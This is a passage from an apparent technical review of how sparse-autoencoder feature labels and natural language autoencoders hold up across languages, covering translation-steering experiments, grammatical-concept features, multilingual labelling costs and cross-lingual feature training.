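The effect is two to three times as large with an English prompt as with a Japanese one. The normal score is lowest with the Japanese prompt, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the smaller effect. The feature may fire less strongly on Japanese instructions, in which case doubling it adds less, or later layers may respond less to it. Comparing how strongly the feature fires on the five prompts would help separate these explanations.

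The effect also depends on the target language. Ablating feature 5717 lowers the score by an average of 6.9 points in the five settings that translate from English with an English prompt, and by 1.1 in the four that translate into English. Part of this gap may come from the measurement. If the model summarises a Chinese text in English instead of translating it, the output is in the expected language and shares some content with the reference, so both the language identifier and COMET can miss the failure.

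Doubling feature 5717 hardly changed the scores on two other tasks, summarising articles and finding names, which suggests that its effect is specific to translation. This is weak evidence, though, because the small model did so badly on these tasks that there was little performance to change. Its Arabic summaries, for example, scored 0.007 out of 1.

### What the other 21 features show

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* concludes that when a feature recurs across languages, its effect carries over less well than the recurrence suggests. The results support a broader warning, because recurrence was poor evidence that a feature affected translation at all, even within one language.

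Most of the other 21 features in Gemma 2 had no effect that could be lost in another language. If a switch must gain at least one point when doubled and lose at least one when ablated, 19 of them were not switches in any of the four settings, including the ones in which the search had found them. This also counts against Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a feature's effect is proportional to how consistently it changes the model's activity, since all 21 had passed a consistency test.

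The two exceptions are in the last two of the model's 26 layers. Feature 8119 at layer 24 gained 1.80 points and lost 3.07 with English-to-Chinese translation, but both signs reversed with Chinese-to-English. Feature 14186 at layer 25 reversed in the same way. Ablating either one, or a third feature at layer 25, hurts translation into Chinese and Japanese and helps translation into English. The Chinese source text and Chinese prompt can't explain this difference, because one of the Japanese settings has both. All three features may favour output in languages other than English, which is a simpler explanation than their function changing with the language. If so, they do the same thing every time, and whether it helps depends on the target language.

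The count of one in 22 is also less clear-cut in Gemma 3. Six other features have the expected signs in all four settings, though most of their effects are below one point. Feature 273 at layer 12 has by far the largest effect. Ablating it causes a drop of 10 to 20 points in every setting, but doubling it also causes a drop, so it doesn't count as a switch. The count therefore includes only features that fit one pattern, and more may affect the output in the same way across languages.

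The researchers also did not ablate several features together. If three features can each start a translation on their own, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three look useless. Some of the 21 features could be redundant in this way.

### Features for number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, started from known concepts. They trained SAEs on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, whose training text is mostly English, and of Aya-23-8B, which Cohere developed for 23 languages. For the SAEs' training data, they used 250 million tokens of the Pile, which is also mostly English.

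For each concept and language, such as past tense in Turkish, the researchers trained a probe on sentences with grammatical annotations. They then estimated how much each feature affects the probe's score m. If the feature has strength a on one input and a′ on a contrasting one, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

This multiplies the change in the feature by the slope of the score, which avoids a separate run of the model for every feature. (The researchers averaged the slope over several points between the two inputs to make the estimate more accurate.)

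Researchers kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared the lists across languages. The Jaccard index reached 0.5 for some concepts, or about 21 shared features out of 32. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

The team called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual features in Llama-3-8B reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%, so a small group of features accounts for most of the effect.

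Some fall was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on these probes. But features common to many languages accounted for nearly all of the fall, even in a mostly English model, and that was not guaranteed. The probes are not part of the model, so this result doesn't yet show that the features affect the model's output.

For this test, the researchers had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one multilingual feature each for tense, number and gender by reading the text that activates it. At each step of the translation, they set the feature to a multiple of its highest recorded strength. They used 64 examples per setting, then gave the finished translations to the unmodified model to see whether the probes detected a change, for example from present to past.

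A single feature was often enough to change the grammar and rarely affected other concepts, though for some concepts one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and some attempts failed or produced nonsense. A few features with a large effect on the probes had little effect on the model's output.

The experiment shows that one feature can change grammar in the same way in several languages. Because the researchers set the feature's strength, the experiment doesn't show that the feature has an equal effect in each language when it fires naturally. If a plural feature needs to be twice as strong in Turkish as in German to have the same effect, it probably affects Turkish output less when it fires naturally.

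### Why one search found more than the other

The way each team chose its features probably explains much of the difference. Brinkmann and colleagues listed features that had already influenced a probe for a particular concept in two or more languages. Nguyen and colleagues required only that a feature fire often and change the model's activity in a consistent direction.

Other studies that start from a known concept also find effects that carry over between languages. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, the researchers replaced the antonym features in English, French and Chinese prompts with synonym features from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of the prompt, and the change took effect at about four times the natural strength in all three languages.

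In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result without SAEs. They trained a direction to control a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are", in one language and then used it in others. For verb number, pronoun gender and questions with a moved object, the directions transferred better than controls across four models and 15 languages. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

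The two success rates aren't directly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues tested all 22 features in the same way and reported every result. Brinkmann and colleagues tested one hand-picked feature per concept on translations and tuned its strength, so their experiment doesn't show what share of the multilingual features would have worked. If Nguyen and colleagues had reported only feature 5717, their method would have looked just as successful. The tasks also differ, since changing a verb from singular to plural is easier than making a model translate.

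Neither study started from labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends holding the content fixed across languages and then checking whether a matched feature keeps its predicted effect. To test a labelled feature this way, researchers would state the effect expected from its label, confirm that effect by ablating the feature in English, and repeat the same ablation on professional translations. Features that fail in English would be excluded before the translations are tested, so any loss of effect in the translations would be a difference between languages.

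## Writing labels that say in which languages they hold

A label could include its limits, such as "diseases, but misses about 30% of cases in Serbian". Karne suggests changing the labelling process to draw top-activating examples from several languages and flag features that fire inconsistently on equivalent texts, but leaves testing both changes to future work. Other researchers have tried parts of these remedies and some alternatives, but their studies don't show that a relabelled dictionary does better in languages left out of the labelling.

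### Examples from many languages

The most obvious remedy is to draw the text sample evenly from several languages. If 15 languages supply equal shares of the passages, and a feature fires equally strongly in all of them, the chance that its top 40 examples include none from a given language is about 6%. A feature that fires less strongly in one language could still have no top examples from that language, so a pipeline would also need a quota, such as two or three passages per language.

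In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) wrote labels from text in 15 languages, though without a quota. Their method, SAE-LAPE, selects features tied to one language. A feature had to fire on more than 10% of that language's tokens and at least 98% of its passages, and less than half as often in every other language. In Llama-3.2-1B, 540 of about two million features met these criteria. GPT-4.1 labelled each one from its 40 top examples, and a language model scored the labels on 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 where it did not.

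Writing the labels cost about $5 and scoring them cost about $45. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $150 to label and $1,400 to score.

Median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This table shows detection results for some of the languages. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the scorer predicted from the label.

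| Language of the features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Korean | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Most of the labels were too narrow. Andrylie and colleagues explain that a label reflects the examples that activate the feature most strongly, which often come from one or a few languages, and misses weaker ones. For example, feature 8775 at layer 12 is highly active in Thai, but its label describes politeness markers in Japanese and Korean. A feature that fires mainly in Turkish got a label about verb endings in Romance languages. Using multilingual text had replaced the bias towards English with a bias towards whichever language activated the feature most.

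The scores are also weak evidence about labels for topics. Each feature fires on at least 98% of the passages in its own language, so nearly all the passages it doesn't fire on are in other languages. For a Korean feature that rarely fires on other languages, the label "Korean text" would score very well without describing any content. The study also didn't label the same features from English text alone, so it can't show whether the extra languages improved the labels.

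Cohere Labs had a different problem with the Tiny Aya labels. The label about Japanese politeness, for a feature that fired most strongly in Tamil, did not fit the evidence given to the labelling model. The team had made only a single quick pass over the features. Better sampling can correct a label based on the wrong examples, but if the labelling model misreads the examples, the label has to come from a model or people who understand the languages.

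### A profile for each label

Another remedy keeps the label and adds measurements of where it holds. Suppose a feature has the label "diseases", and researchers run it on 100 sentences about diseases in English and on professional translations of the same sentences. The results, which are invented but close to Karne's averages, could look like this:

| Language | Sentences missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
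|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 of 100 | 8% | 4–15% |
| Russian | 15 of 100 | 15% | 9–23% |
| Serbian | 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |

The label could then read: "Diseases. Fires on about 92% of English sentences about diseases, 85% of Russian ones and 70% of Serbian ones (100 sentences each). Not tested in other languages." Without the last sentence, a reader could assume that the feature also works in Chinese. If the Serbian sentences mix the two alphabets, the profile should list each alphabet separately, since an average of 30% could combine 26% in Latin letters with 34% in Cyrillic.

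With these numbers, a user can correct for the misses. If the feature flags 92 sentences in an English archive and 70 in a Serbian archive of the same size, the Serbian archive seems to contain about a quarter less text on diseases. Dividing each count by that language's rate in the profile gives 100 sentences in each archive. This correction ignores false alarms, so a full profile would also include how often the feature fires on other topics in each language.

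It is better to have a person or a model choose the profile's English sentences by topic, without seeing the feature's activity. Choosing sentences on which the feature already fires in English would bring back the selection problems in Karne's test. The translations have the same topics, so nobody has to repeat the selection in Serbian.

Finding enough sentences takes the most effort. Karne's test has 300 sentences, and the features that passed the content check at layer 16 have fewer than four sentences each on average. With four sentences, the only possible miss rates are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Testing each of 16,384 features on 100 sentences would take about 1.6 million sentences in every language, though features on similar topics could share some. Full profiles therefore make the most sense for the few features that somebody plans to use in a monitor or an audit.

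A rougher profile needs much less text. The Cohere Labs census, for example, used about 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 61 languages. At 45 tokens per sentence, the average for Serbian in Cyrillic with Gemma's tokenizer, that is under three million tokens, less than the sample behind Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma-2-2B. But activation counts from such a profile need the correction that Cohere Labs made for languages such as Irish, whose text activates far more features than text in other languages.

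Counts alone also don't show whether a feature fires on the same content in each language. Because the sentences are parallel, researchers could check this with the same data. That check would be enough for the warning flag Karne proposes, even for features with too few examples to estimate a miss rate precisely.

### Several descriptions for one feature

PRISM, a method by Kopf and colleagues (2025), gives each feature several descriptions. Karne explains that it is meant for features that respond to several unrelated things.

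The same idea could help with features whose meaning depends on the language. Researchers could group a feature's examples by language and write one description per group. The Thai feature above might then have one description for Japanese and Korean politeness markers and another for whatever activates it in Thai. Researchers would have to search for examples in each language separately, because a mainly English sample would mostly produce descriptions of English text.

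Writing a separate description for each of 15 languages would multiply the cost by 15. At the prices Andrylie and colleagues paid, a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $2,300 to label and $20,000 to score. A labelling model can also describe the same pattern in different words, so researchers would have to check whether the Thai description predicts the feature's firing on Thai text better than the Japanese description does.

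Writing a separate description for each language would do little to reveal ordinary misses, where a feature fails to fire on some relevant sentences. If the "diseases" feature fires on 92% of the relevant sentences in English and 70% in Serbian, the examples in both languages are still about diseases, so both descriptions would be too. Only measuring how often the feature fires in each language would reveal the gap.

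### Describing what a feature promotes

A label can also describe a feature's effect on the model's output. Andrylie and colleagues multiply a feature's decoder row d by the model's unembedding matrix W_U, which converts an activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

softmax(W_U d)

The feature most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest values. Computing these values takes one multiplication per feature and no example text, so the language of the examples can't bias the result. Neuronpedia's newer labelling prompts include a list of such tokens alongside the examples.

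Some of these lists are easy to interpret. A French feature at layer 5 promotes "France", "Antoine" and "Québec", as well as the Korean and Chinese names for France. A Chinese feature in the last layer promotes the Chinese words for "submit", "register", "log in" and "install", which suggests text from websites or software.

Other lists of promoted tokens are useless as labels. Two Korean features, at layers 10 and 12, both respond to text about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. The layer 12 feature promotes "Korea", "Seoul" and "Kim", but the layer 10 feature's top tokens include "Mori", "Petty", "Touch" and ".jp". The multiplication skips all later layers, so it can miss what an early feature does. Andrylie and colleagues find that features in shallower layers tend to promote generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages.

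The lists also depend on the tokenizer. Llama-3.2-1B's tokenizer doesn't fully cover languages such as Korean, Japanese and Chinese, and some promoted tokens are fragments of characters that can't be displayed. A feature that promotes a Serbian word may likewise appear to promote two or three meaningless syllables.

An output-based description therefore depends less on the language of the examples, but it covers only the feature's effect on the output. It doesn't show whether the feature fires on Serbian text. It also can't show whether the effect is weaker in Serbian, because the decoder row and the list are the same for every input. Andrylie and colleagues publish the lists without scoring them as descriptions, so the lists' value as labels in any language is unknown.

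### Keeping only what survives translation

Researchers can also try to remove the effect of language from the features before interpreting them. In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) used ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a field) about academic conferences. A set of 174 reference matches paired equivalent concepts across the ontologies, such as "Author" in two of them.

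They turned each concept into a short or a longer English text and used Google Translate to translate it into French and Chinese. They ran every version through Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they kept only the features that fired in both English and the translation, and averaged their strengths. If this isolates meaning, matching concepts should have more similar features than other pairs. The table shows the correlation between feature similarity and the reference matches, averaged over layers.

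| Features used | Short text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| English and French | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| English and Chinese | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The correlation rose in all four comparisons, though only slightly for the longer French texts. The paper is inconsistent about the Chinese results, because its text describes a small increase for the short version and a decrease for the longer one. The experiment also has no English-only control. Keeping only the features shared by two English wordings might have raised the correlation as much, since rewording also removes some features.

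Most of the features disappear in this process. In the researchers' example, the English text about authors activates 11 features, and only three remain after comparison with the Chinese version. According to their existing labels, these three respond to the token "Sant", to numerical outputs and to the token "N", none of which has anything to do with authors. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't match the concept, but argue that the remaining features represent its meaning more purely.

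For labelling, the method could at best select features worth describing. It requires one extra translation and run per text, but somebody still has to write and test the labels. It also discards features that fire only in English, although users need to know about those too.

### Training features to be shared

Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train a new autoencoder whose features are more alike across languages. Bogdanov and Huang trained their SAE to reconstruct the activation vectors and, through the added objective mentioned earlier, to give similar features to solutions of the same maths problem in any language and different features to solutions of different problems.

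They also tested whether the shared features are interchangeable. For two solutions to the same problem, one in each language, they took the features active in both, replaced the features' strengths in one language with those from the other, and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed per feature swapped. A smaller change means that the two languages use the features in more similar ways.

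| Model | Shared features, ordinary SAE | Shared features, new SAE | Layers with a smaller change per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 11–62% | 16–69% | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |

The new objective clearly helped only in the Qwen models. In Gemma, swapping features became more disruptive at every layer, and at layer 28 the change per feature almost quadrupled. Features can therefore fire together more consistently across languages without having the same effect in each.

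Some of the gains in Qwen also appear only when the change is divided by the number of features. At layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B, the change per feature fell by 37%, but the number of shared features rose from about 19 to 47, so the total change grew by more than half. The swap altered the model's most likely next token in 30% of cases, up from 26%. At layer 20, both the change per feature and the total change fell.

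The method also left more features that never fired. In the ordinary SAEs, more than 99% of features fired at least sometimes, but in the new ones only 84 to 88% did for Llama and the later layers of the smaller Qwen model. The full experiment took about 60 hours on a single graphics card, so computing time is not the main obstacle. But the SAEs were trained on solutions to at most 202 maths problems per model, and a dictionary for general text would need far broader parallel data.

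Bogdanov and Huang examined a few of the most widely shared features but did not test labels for them. A retrained dictionary has new features, so the old labels no longer apply. Each new label would need the same tests in other languages.

### Translating a whole activation vector into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid feature labels altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system developed at Anthropic that consists of two language models. The first turns an activation vector h into a written explanation, and the second tries to recover h from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered vector ĥ close to the original, so it minimises

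‖h − ĥ‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that ordinary English takes the place of the learned dictionary in these autoencoders. They have no top-activating examples for English to dominate. A second model can recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the vectors from the paper's explanations.

But English can still dominate the training. The formula doesn't require readable explanations, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a language model might be processing at the end of a passage. After that, the reward depends on the average error over a large text collection. If 0.2% of the text were Serbian, and the system recovered 75% of the variation in other languages but none in Serbian, the overall figure would fall only from 75% to 74.85%. Karne expects NLA descriptions, like labels, to be accurate on the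 inputs used to build them and to fail unnoticed on others.

Failures could be even harder to notice with an NLA, because it always produces a fluent explanation, whereas a feature that misses a Serbian sentence stays at zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations often contain false details about the text. Claims about the text's general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several tokens. We don't yet know whether these findings hold equally in Serbian.

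The paper's evidence on other languages doesn't answer this question. Translating the explanations into French only slightly reduced how well the second model recovered the vectors, so the explanations don't have to be in English, but the question here is about the language of the input. Another experiment examined five conversations in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations mentioned the right language well before the model used it, which helped the team find faulty training data with translated prompts and untranslated answers. The NLA can evidently detect that a model is about to use Russian, but this doesn't show that it describes Russian text as accurately as English text.

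A test on parallel text would be fairly easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, the model in Karne's main test, with 1.5 days of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors. Explanations are about 500 tokens long, so explaining the last token of each of Karne's 300 original sentences in all four versions would take about 600,000 tokens. A judge who saw only the explanations could then try to identify each sentence's topic. If the judge succeeded less often with the Serbian versions, the NLA would have the same problem as the labels.

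The layer may affect the result. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to keep a secret word. For six of these words, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given a vector from an earlier layer. A new version that reads 28 layers at once was more sensitive to this information from earlier layers. It could help with Serbian, because labelled features miss more Serbian sentences in the later layers, but it would also be harder to tell which layer its explanations describe.
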